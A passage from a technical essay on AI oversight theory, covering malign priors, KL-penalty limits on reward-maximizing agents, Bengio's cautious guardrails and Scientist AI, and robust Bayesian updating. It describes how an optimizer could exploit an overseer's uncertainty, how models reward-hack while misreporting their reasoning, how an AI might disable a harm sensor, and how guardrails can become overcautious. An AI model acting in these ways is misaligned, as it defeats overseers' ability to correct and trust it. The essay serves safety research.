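If the direct hypothesis takes 600 bits to specify, the log-loss bound implies that the Bayes mixture's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's by at most 600 bits, whatever the simulators do. The data refute a malign hypothesis when it makes a false prediction, and with enough data such hypotheses run out. This is the best general reason to think the argument must go wrong somewhere.

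But the simulators can choose when to use up the 600 bits. Suppose malign hypotheses outweigh the direct one by 1,024 to one and all make the same false prediction. The mixture then gives the true outcome a probability of about one in 1,000, which adds about 10 bits to its loss. The bound allows sixty such predictions, so it doesn't prevent a single one from persuading the overseer to approve something that kills everybody.

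Training the overseer for a long time before it rules on anything doesn't solve this, since the simulators can predict correctly throughout training and until the decision they care about. Being refuted afterwards doesn't matter to them. In the comments on Wyeth's post, a defender of the universal prior argued that the bound guarantees that a predictor works well. The reply was that a predictor with goals can stay far below the bound and choose when to make its errors.

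A malign hypothesis loses no weight for a false forecast that is never tested. Like Leike and Hutter's trap, it can predict that a harmless action would be harmful, which deters the overseer from taking the action and refuting it. But someone has to put Leike and Hutter's trap into the prior, whereas the simulators would already be in it.

In other cases, the predictor learns the true answer too late. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that has to forecast what a person will write after thinking in a sealed room for a year. People would act on the forecast at once, but the predictor would see the real answer only after the year was over. Christiano's 2012 definition is worse, because no one ever carries out the deliberation that the AI has to predict, so no data could expose a lie about it.

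Wyeth thinks the danger fades. The simulators have to specify when they will intervene, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the moments worth attacking become rarer over time. An overseer that survives enough of them should conclude that nobody is going to intervene. But the process is slow, and he allows that fear of the simulators could affect decisions for many years. Wei Dai doubts that the danger has to fade, because the simulators can end each simulation soon after they intervene and start a new one from the point the real world has reached.

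### Repairs

If the simulators' advantage comes from the bridge rule, the natural repair is a prior without one. Kosoy's proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses hypotheses about what the world is like and which computations take place in it, rather than about what one observer will see. This would remove the row for picking out the camera from the table above. The direct hypothesis would then take 400 bits and the malign one 538, putting the simulators 138 bits behind instead of 10 bits ahead.

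This doesn't remove every malign hypothesis. These hypotheses would regain some of their advantage if our physics had a feature that only simulators would explain. Kosoy's example is a physical constant whose exact value happens to be one that simulators like to use, but she thinks we should then take them seriously too. Christiano has doubted that dropping the bridge rule is enough. Like Matolcsi, he would rather have the AI evaluate which of its actions lead to good consequences across all the worlds it might be in than predict what it will see next.

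Closing even most of the gap could help a great deal. An overseer that considers every hypothesis with a probability of at least one in a billion will still consider the true one if the malign hypotheses are no more than about 30 bits ahead. If they are 138 bits ahead, the true hypothesis would fall below any threshold that designers could use.

A cruder repair is to exclude every hypothesis in which someone is simulating us, but these hypotheses are hard to identify. No general procedure can determine from a program's code what it will eventually do, including whether someone will evolve in the universe it simulates and try to influence our predictor. Designers might exclude slow programs instead, but someone in the discussion of Wyeth's post pointed out that this would also exclude our own universe, which takes an immense amount of computation to simulate. The predictor would then have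 to rely on whatever fast program happened to predict well, and that program might be another predictor with its own prior and possibly its own goals.

Another suggestion in that discussion was to leave the prior alone and have the AI refuse to give in to simulators, as a person might refuse on principle to pay blackmailers. Simulators who foresaw the refusal would have no reason to try. The objection was that an agent has to use its beliefs to recognize blackmail. To an agent with malign hypotheses in its prior, those hypotheses look like facts about what will happen next rather than threats.

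Christiano has also proposed replacing the prior with human judgment. His worry there was an ordinary one, that anyone who trains a neural network implicitly adopts a prior that nobody chose and that people might not endorse. In his scheme, an optimizer searches for a written description $z$ of how the world works that gets the highest score on

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

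Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the description $z$ before they see the data, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability they would give answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ if they believed the description. A neural network then learns to predict what people would say about new questions, given the best $z$. Program length no longer matters, so a story about simulators in another universe gets only as much prior weight as people give it.

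But a description good enough to compete with a neural network would be far too long for anyone to read. People would need AI systems to help them judge it, and those systems would have implicit priors too. An optimizer that searches for descriptions people find plausible may also find one that is merely persuasive.

*Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* starts from a similar idea and tries to define a prior mathematically from a user's beliefs. It requires those beliefs to obey only a few basic rules of logic, and it leaves out rules that would come closer to making the beliefs generate conclusions on their own. The proposal is a sketch, and its author calls most of the mathematics "pseudomath".

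## What can an optimizer do with behaviour the overseer cannot rule out?

An agent can exploit an overseer's uncertainty even if the overseer's prior contains no malign hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues proved this for a Bayesian imitator whose predictions of what trusted humans would do constrain an agent trying to maximize reward.

The arrangement is modelled on a common way of training language models. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the original. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula:

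$$r = r_\theta - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the score from a learned reward model, $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its probabilities for each action), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's policy, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the score only roughly measures what people want, and optimizing a model too hard for it can produce nonsense. The idealized version replaces the original model with a Bayesian imitator that uses the universal prior, and the agent plans optimally within a fixed KL budget for its whole lifetime.

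### Close to the imitator, far from the humans

Suppose the trusted operators of a hospital database never switch off its audit log. After watching them for a while, the imitator assigns a 1% probability to their switching it off. This prediction is good, with a KL divergence of the operators from the imitator of only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. An agent that switches off the log 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly, so it incurs no penalty. But its KL divergence from the operators is infinite, because it assigns positive probability to an action they never take.

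Cohen and colleagues use an example of this form to show that an agent and the humans can both have a small divergence from the imitator while the agent's divergence from the humans is infinite. Training makes the humans' divergence from the imitator small, but safety depends on the agent's divergence from the humans, which training does not control.

The agent can also make an action more likely than the imitator does. Raising its probability from $q$ to $p$ costs

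$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For an action to which the imitator gives one chance in a million, the costs are:

| Agent's probability of taking the action | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|
| one in a million | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 13.8 |

Making the action certain costs ln(1/$q$), so a one-in-a-trillion action costs only twice as much as a one-in-a-million action.

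The imitator has made no mistake here. It has seen too little to rule out the action, and one in a million may be a reasonable probability given what it has seen. If the imitator acted on its own, it would take the action about one time in a million. The harm comes from the optimizer, which exploits that small probability to make the action much more likely.

Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. If the designers limited total variation distance to 1%, the agent could take the most rewarding forbidden action 1% of the time, even if the designers measured that distance from the humans' actual policy. Any finite limit on KL divergence from that policy would rule the action out completely.

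### The theorem and its proof

Let $K(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. Let $E$ be an event that a program can recognize in the agent's history and that happens for the first time at time $t$. Let $U$ be any utility function a program can compute, with values between 0 and 1, and let $v$ be any target below the best expected utility achievable from then on, judged by the mixture's own predictions about the world. The theorem says that some policy beats the target while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is less than

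$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) \ \text{ bits}$$

where $\xi$ is the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for a planning search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. One bit is 0.69 nats.

The proof pairs each hypothesis $h$ about how the trusted humans behave with the variant "act like $h$ until $E$ has happened, then search for a policy that beats the target and follow it". The variant needs at most $\Delta$ more bits of code than $h$, so the universal prior gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $h$. The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no earlier data can change that ratio. When $E$ happens, the variants together therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior. The mixture then gives any course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times its probability under the reward-maximizing policy, which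 keeps the divergence below $\Delta$ bits.

The log-loss bound uses the same inequality. A mixture never predicts much worse than any hypothesis it includes, which protects a predictor. But the mixture also includes a reward-maximizer, so it is never far from that hypothesis either.

Most of the penalty comes at the start. Suppose the variants have a posterior probability of one in a million, or about 20 bits, and all the other hypotheses give each of the maximizer's actions a 50% chance. The maximizer's first 20 actions add 19 bits to the penalty, and all its later actions together add at most one more. The imitator updates on the agent's actions as if the trusted humans had taken them, so after 20 actions it already assigns a probability of about 50% to the humans behaving this way.

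If the utility is just the sum of the rewards, a $\Delta$ of a few dozen bits is enough to get within 1% of the best expected utility. The program for this utility is very short. The last term is also small, even though a long history has a minuscule probability. Describing a number such as $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ takes little more than describing its exponent, and the prover can adjust $v$ until the product has this form.

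The agent can save its whole budget by copying the imitator until a simple new event occurs, and then use all of it. A small budget doesn't guarantee safety, because $\Delta$ is only an upper limit on the budget that near-optimal behaviour needs, and an agent without enough budget to take an action with certainty can still take it with some probability. With a lifetime budget of one nat, it could take the one-in-a-million action from the table with a probability of nearly one in ten.

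### Why more data helps so slowly

The number of human actions the imitator has seen does not appear in $\Delta$. More data helps only because, as simple events occur, the events that remain unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with the simplest one of your second month of life.

They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the fact that reaching step $T$ is always unprecedented, and that some enormous values of $T$ have very short descriptions.

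An event that remote may never matter, but powers of two show a similar effect much sooner. The next power of two is $2^{20}$ after a million steps and $2^{40}$ after a trillion. Describing the exponent 40 takes about one bit more than describing 20, so for events of this kind, the maximizer's policy requires only about 0.7 nats more when there is a million times as much data. The human record stops before step $2^{40}$, so it can't rule out the hypothesis that people change their behaviour at that step.

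Clock times make the proof easy, but real novelty is also common. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets but still keep encountering road conditions that nobody has recorded.

### The silent teacher

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues tried a small version of this with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. The agent's reward was a separate model's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. A fixed penalty per token (a word or part of a word) had worked badly, because the agent either ignored it or never learned anything, so the experimenters limited the agent to a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

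With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the scoring model rated as neutral, at 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more reward, into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it stayed silent only part of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget did not make silence less frequent, and with 20 nats it made silence more frequent.

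GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can always do something that the imitator would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from human behaviour than from the imitator's.

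The experiment shows that an optimizer can easily push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would not follow, but it doesn't confirm the whole argument. The theorem needs policies that are simple because they maximize reward, and silence is simple for unrelated reasons. Mixtral also isn't an explicit Bayesian, and Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

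Complicated exploits can require a far larger KL divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings of tokens that a reward model would score highly. The original language model gave the best string a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. Using it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So a KL penalty works well against gibberish but much less well against simple behaviour such as silence.

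### Later tests

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on programming tasks whose tests were easy to cheat, using three strengths of KL penalty, including zero. All four models learned to cheat under most of the penalty strengths. This is a weaker test than the theorem calls for, because the prompts described the tricks and told the models not to use them, so the tricks were hardly improbable under the original models. A more worrying result for an overseer is that the strongest penalty made a 32-billion-parameter model more likely to describe a genuine attempt at the problem in its written reasoning while submitting code that cheated.

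This fits a guess in the forum discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* that the penalty mostly keeps sentences sounding natural and does little to restrain long-term plans.

Some evidence also favours the penalty. When *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate computers, those without a KL penalty got worse in evaluation while their training reward rose, and a small penalty made the results more consistent. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the penalty helped greatly with an ordinary reward model but was a hindrance with one trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which concerns a much stronger optimizer.

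The theorem also proves only that a highly rewarded policy with a small penalty exists, and training may not find it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained agents on text puzzles in which the usual tool had stopped working. Across 400 runs, whether an agent learned to use a different tool depended on how often the model would have tried it and won before training. This suggests that ordinary training would rarely reinforce a one-in-a-million action, because the agent would rarely try it. The agent in the theorem doesn't have this limitation, because it can work out an action's consequences without trying it.

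### How much depends on the idealization?

The proof requires a prior that includes a reward-maximizer among its hypotheses about human behaviour. The universal prior includes one because it does not depend on running time, and a program for an exhaustive planning search is short even though it would take extremely long to run. A prior restricted to fast programs would exclude that search but still include simple bad habits such as silence.

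Real imitators may also lack the uncertainty that the optimizer exploits. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) found that neural networks trained to copy experts became more certain in situations far from the demonstrations, where they should have become less certain. The penalty then keeps the agent close to a guess with no basis. Replacing the networks with a model that stays uncertain in new situations made the agents learn much better, but an optimizer can also exploit this justified uncertainty.

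The reference policy isn't always an imitator of humans. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the penalty from the best model so far in training, because measuring it from the original model made performance deteriorate quickly. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and a reference that has already learned to pursue reward is not obviously safer.

The other assumption is that very high reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues argue that the reward will differ from what people want, and that the surest way to keep it at its maximum may be to seize control of the process that awards it. If the reward measured exactly what people want, the theorem would be good news, because the agent could do nearly as well as possible for a small penalty.

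Kwa and colleagues show that the effect of relaxing the KL penalty depends on the kind of error in the reward. If the errors are independent of true quality and extreme ones are rare enough, then under their conditions, relaxing the penalty can make the best policy's true quality arbitrarily high. If extreme errors are common enough, an agent can give itself a $c/t$ chance of an error of size $t$. This adds about $c$ to its average reward, while the KL penalty shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. This failure occurs even when the reference policy is the trusted humans themselves. Capping the reward prevents it, but the reward in Cohen and colleagues' theorem is already capped. An agent that seizes control of its reward also breaks the independence assumption, because the same act raises the reward and harms people.

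*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a harsher penalty than KL divergence: the chi-squared divergence, applied to how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. Making a one-in-a-million action certain gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. If the reward correlates with what people want under the reference policy's behaviour, this method can guarantee a minimum improvement over that policy. But the harsher penalty would also deter a harmless or valuable action that the imitator is equally unlikely to take.

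LessWrong readers debated this trade-off under a post of the abstract by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues. One argued that an agent that can extrapolate reward to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too, so the penalty should remain informative wherever the reward does. Another replied that reward extends further, because people would happily reward an agent for curing malaria even if no human would have thought of some of the steps. Cohen and colleagues accept some of this loss and suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

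## Does it help to trust the most cautious plausible hypothesis?

An overseer that averages over its hypotheses may approve a disastrous action because the hypotheses that predict the disaster have too little weight. Bengio and colleagues instead propose a guardrail that vetoes an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts too much harm from it.

They illustrate this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which member. If the committee votes, the others may outvote that member. If it acts on the most pessimistic forecast of harm, that forecast is at least as high as the correct member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail also needs a rule for deciding which ones to consult.

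### Bounds for independent and arbitrary data

For independent data, the rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and selects the theory with the largest product. After some finite number of observations, the probability of harm predicted by the selected theory is never below the true probability, because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior and any theory with a larger product must therefore predict a higher probability of harm.

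Before that point, the rule can fail. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 10% and predicts a 50% chance of harm, while a false theory has a posterior of 90% and predicts 10%. The products are 0.05 and 0.09, so the overseer trusts the false theory. The theorem doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

For arbitrary data, the guardrail uses a plausible set. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps theory $i$ if

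$$P(i \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{j \text{ ranked no lower than } i} P(j \mid D)$$

The threshold $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps only the most probable theory and smaller values admit more. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true theory and $\delta$ the failure rate the designers will tolerate. If $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability predicted by any theory in the plausible set, for any action at any time. This follows from Ville's inequality, because the true theory's posterior has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever falling below $\delta w$, and a theory at or above that level is always in the set.

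If the truth has a prior weight of one in a million and the designers tolerate a 5% failure rate, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.000001, or 5 in 100 million. When the top theory has half the posterior, a set with that threshold can contain up to about 14 million theories, and any one of them can block an action.

In the script example, the "faulty" hypothesis has a prior of 20%, so keeping the failure rate to 5% requires an $\alpha$ just under 1%. The overseer then vetoes the script until the posterior for "faulty" drops below 1%, which takes at least six clean runs instead of two. An AI that reports every run but chooses when to stop gets a faulty script approved about 3% of the time, compared with 31% when the overseer averages. The extra caution also delays sound scripts, which need about ten runs on average to be approved instead of about three.

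### Exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each 0 or 1, which the agent can see. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. Rewards contain random noise, and the agent favours the arms it expects to give the highest reward.

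If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, which models a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The results cover 10,000 episodes and several limits on the acceptable risk per pull.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
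| uses the true theory | near zero at strict risk limits, high at a 10% limit | the benchmark |
| averages over theories | zero at strict limits, frequent at looser ones | generally below the benchmark |
| plausible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | low | low, because it rejects almost everything |
| plausible set, middling $\alpha$ | similar to averaging | similar to averaging |
| plausible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | frequent | higher, until early deaths start to reduce it |
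| largest product | about as cautious as the plausible set with a low $\alpha$ | about the same as that set |

Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at the 10% limit, because the limit applied to the risk of each action and not to the total risk. Over 25 pulls with a 10% risk each, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The useful settings also had no guarantee. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. With a large $\alpha$, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the safer arms. It usually underestimated the risk for arms with a true risk of 50%.

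The experiment also tested the guardrail under favourable conditions. The true theory was always in the class, every explosion was visible, and the agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Theories that nobody tests

A small $\alpha$ admits theories that, like Leike and Hutter's trap, predict disaster from a harmless action that nobody has tried. Because the guardrail blocks that action, nobody ever collects the data that would rule these theories out.

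The trap can control an agent only if it has most of the prior weight, but here a tiny weight is enough. Under the universal prior, such a theory that takes 20 more bits to describe than the truth keeps about a millionth of the truth's weight forever. If $\alpha$ is 5 in 100 million, the theory stays in the plausible set even when the truth has nearly all the posterior weight.

Malign hypotheses can't get a harmful action approved as long as the true theory is also in the set, however much they outweigh that theory. But a single malign hypothesis in the set can block any action. This is harmless only if refusing is always safe, and refusing may not be safe when the action is to pause an AI or repair a security hole.

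Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce it. The designers can't simply raise $\alpha$ until the overseer becomes useful, because the guarantee depends on the prior weight of the truth, which they don't know. The guarantee may fail without warning if they overestimate that weight, and the overseer may be paralysed if they underestimate it. Under the universal prior, allowing for a truth ten bits longer makes $\alpha$ about a thousand times smaller, so the set can hold about a thousand times as many theories.

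The class also has to be countable. A uniform prior over all warning rates gives each rate a probability of zero, so no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. Rounding the rates to whole percentages makes the class finite, but then the true rate is probably not in it.

### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

The plausible set gives some protection against an AI tampering with the record of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether the variable "harm" means that harm has occurred or that the system has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so data don't change the odds between them.

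Suppose "occurred" has 1% of the posterior and "recorded" has 99%. An AI proposes to disable a sensor before doing something dangerous. The first theory predicts a 90% chance of harm, and the second predicts none, because nothing will appear in the record. An overseer that averages the two predictions puts the risk at 0.9% and approves the action under a 5% limit. A guardrail with an $\alpha$ of 1% or less still includes the first theory, so it vetoes the action.

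This protection matters most before the recording first fails. Until then, with a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are very likely to remain in the set. If harm occurs and the record shows none, the "occurred" theory loses weight because it was wrong about the record, even though it was right about the harm, and it may drop out of the set. If the "occurred" theory also treats tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But someone has to make sure that such a theory is in the class with enough weight, because ordinary data won't favour it.

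### Does checking realizability restate the safety problem?

All these bounds assume realizability, which can be a strong assumption. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a theory includes how the agent chooses its actions, so the true theory has to describe the AI under oversight as well as its surroundings.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the guardrail, accepts the theorems but argues that this assumption makes them circular. To check the assumption, the designers would have to verify that some theory in the class correctly models every detail of the world relevant to harm. For an AI that works in open-ended settings, the critique argues, this is the same problem as making the AI safe. It adds that if the assumption fails, the guarantee disappears entirely rather than weakening gradually.

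The charge of circularity seems too strong, because one can know that a list contains the right answer without knowing which answer it is. A list of all 10,000 four-digit codes contains the code to any four-digit lock. Similarly, designers can make the class of theories very broad without knowing which theory is true. But each theory then gets less prior weight, which forces $\alpha$ down and brings back the paralysis. Breadth therefore replaces the problem of including the truth with the problem of acting despite millions of false alarms, and the critique is right that no theorem has yet solved both.

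The guarantee also weakens gradually in some cases. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues point out that the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence can take its place in the convergence result. For arbitrary data, Ville's inequality still limits how far the Bayes mixture can outpredict the truth, even if the truth isn't in the class. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a false theory whose log loss is never more than $c$ nats above the truth's keeps a posterior of at least

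$$\delta\, e^{-c} \times \text{its prior weight}$$

If that theory predicts at least as much harm as the truth does, it can stand in for the truth. But this protection fades as data accumulate. A theory that loses 0.001 nats per observation falls about 10 nats behind after 10,000 observations, so the designers would have to make $\alpha$ about 22,000 times smaller to keep it.

It fades quickly in the earlier example where hypothesis A understated the disaster rate a hundredfold and hypothesis B had it right. If the two start out equally likely, B's probability typically falls below 5 in 100 million after about 300 actions, which leaves A as the most cautious plausible hypothesis.

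Bengio and colleagues also hope to derive bounds from partial theories, much as people cautiously consider what could go wrong without explaining everything else. Such bounds would not require one theory to be right about the whole world, but nobody has proved them yet.

### Asking instead of refusing

An overseer that can consult a person can ask for help instead of approving or refusing an action. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents an imitator that asks a human demonstrator for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda published the imitator in full in 2022.

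Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that the demonstrator will run a backup and a 30% chance that she will update the software, while a second gives 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lowest probability that any model gives each action, so it runs the backup with a probability of 60%, updates the software with a probability of 30%, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 10%. If we add a malign model that gives a 100% chance that she will switch off the audit log, and the other models give this no chance, the lowest probability for every action is zero. The imitator then asks, and her answer refutes the malign model.

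Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in control remains unlikely with the imitator in control. Their theorem holds even in a world that never resets, where mistakes may be permanent, and the imitator's requests for help quickly become rarer. Each answer provides data exactly where the models disagree, so the overcautious theories that paralyse the guardrail are eventually eliminated.

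This approach also addresses optimizers that exploit behaviour an ordinary Bayesian imitator can't rule out. If even one plausible model gives zero probability to switching off the audit log, so does the cautious imitator. An optimizer with any finite limit on its KL divergence from that imitator then can't switch off the log.

The proof assumes that the class contains a correct model of the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that this is easier to achieve than including a correct model of the whole world, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Christiano was more worried about how many questions the imitator would have to ask. He described $N$ models, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. On one decision, all the false models agree on a catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false model disagrees with the rest. The imitator can't tell which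 decision is the dangerous one, because it always sees one model disagreeing with all the others, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to one over the correct model's prior weight, which may be astronomically small for a model of a human.

Cohen thought this case was far-fetched. Most models that start with more weight than the truth would fail on ordinary observations, many at a time, long before any decision that mattered. The truth's main remaining rivals would be models that predict well except for deliberate errors. Many of these models would probably err at the same favourable moments, so one answer could eliminate a large share of them.

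Kosoy then sketched a way to ask fewer questions. Assume that the truth has a prior weight of at least $w$ and that all malign models together have at most $m$. For a yes-or-no prediction, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the surviving models on each side. It answers without asking if one side leads by more than $m$, since malign models can't have produced that lead, or if the other side is empty. Otherwise it asks. In the simplest case, where every model makes definite predictions, the number of questions is roughly

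$$\log_2\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m}{w}$$

If $m$ is one in a million and $w$ is one in a billion, this comes to about 1,020 questions, instead of up to a billion.

Christiano agreed that this settled the question for human behaviour without randomness, and expected random behaviour to square the ratio $m/w$, turning a thousand questions into about a million. But he thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is $2^{100}$ or more, which would make either method hopeless. Kosoy was more optimistic that a better prior could keep the ratio small. She argued that most biases in the prior would favour simulators from similarly biased universes, who would tend to target universes like their own and so neglect ours. Christiano found it frightening to depend on closing every gap that an attacker might exploit.

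He also questioned whether asking is always safe. If many AI systems that run important services meet the same unfamiliar situation, they may all stop at once and wait for people. An adversary that can create unfamiliar situations could cause this deliberately, even if it can't corrupt any predictions.

### Scientist AI in late 2026

Bengio's guardrail is part of Scientist AI, a programme to build an AI that understands the world without having goals in it. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is developing it. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026).

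LawZero released its main safety argument in July. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a neural network that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the network learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as a way to keep the predictor from developing goals that nobody gave it.

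The new guardrail replaces the most cautious plausible theory's probability with the predictor's own, which approximates an average over theories. It compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it doesn't. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause serious harm, so the system withholds it.

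Because the guardrail measures the increase in the log-odds of harm, a theory with little weight can still block an action when the background risk is low. In the disabled-sensor example, a theory with 1% of the posterior predicts a 90% chance of harm. Suppose the limit is a doubling of the odds. If the background risk is 0.01%, disabling the sensor raises the risk of harm to about 0.9%, and the guardrail blocks the action. If the background risk is 1%, the risk of harm rises to only 1.9%, and the guardrail allows the action. The earlier guardrail would have blocked it in both cases.

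The 2026 paper explicitly requires realizability and defends this on the grounds that the class is broad, since it includes theories in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length. Its central theorem concerns a different risk, that training produces a dangerous predictor. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most $C \times R$. For example, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make dangerous predictors at most a thousand times as common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

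Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a chatbot had to get past the guardrail on 100 occasions with each of 100 users, and 1% of predictors made each error independently, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20000}$. They don't assume independence in the theorem, and a single cause, such as one false belief about what counts as harm, could produce all the errors. Nobody can compute $R$ or $C$ directly, but finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss would refute the claim that $R$ is small.

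*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, an earlier post by Bengio, argued that more computing power could make this kind of system safer, because its estimates would move closer to the true Bayesian posterior. But an inconsistent prior, a missing hypothesis or a malign one corrupts the posterior itself, so a better approximation would reproduce the error more accurately. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover such errors, because it calculates a predictor's danger using the ideal posterior. The safety argument also relies on a separate assumption that a guardrail based on this posterior would keep the total risk acceptable, and it leaves out attacks on the prior or the training data.

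Much of the system remains to be built. The July paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no complete algorithm for it. As of late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page still described guardrails for AI agents as something the organization expects Scientist AI to provide.

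## What do robust versions of Bayes' rule repair, and at what cost?

A cautious guardrail is limited by the posterior it uses, so statisticians have also tried to repair the posterior. Most of their methods keep the hypotheses and the prior but change how much each observation counts.

### Tempering and SafeBayes

Tempering raises each hypothesis's likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\,P(D \mid h)^{\eta}$$

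Raising the likelihood to a power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and raising it to a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With a power of one-half, 200 observations shift the odds about as far as 100 would under Bayes' rule.

Raising the likelihood to a power slightly below 1 is sometimes enough. In Grünwald and Langford's classification problem, the lucky classifier had a weight of about $2^{-0.7m}$ after $m$ examples, and the good one had $2^{-0.72m}$. A power of 0.9 leaves the lucky classifier's weight unchanged because its record is perfect, but it raises the good one's weight to $2^{-0.65m}$, which is now the larger of the two. The same power defeats the comb-like densities in Barron's counterexample. A comb that fits all $n$ observations now has $2^{0.9n}$ times the truth's likelihood instead of $2^n$ times, but its chance of fitting them all is still only $2^{-n}$.

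The best power depends on the unknown truth. SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, chooses it from the data. For each power on a list (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), the algorithm goes through the observations in order. Before each observation, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones. It then calculates the average log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior, and selects the power with the lowest total:

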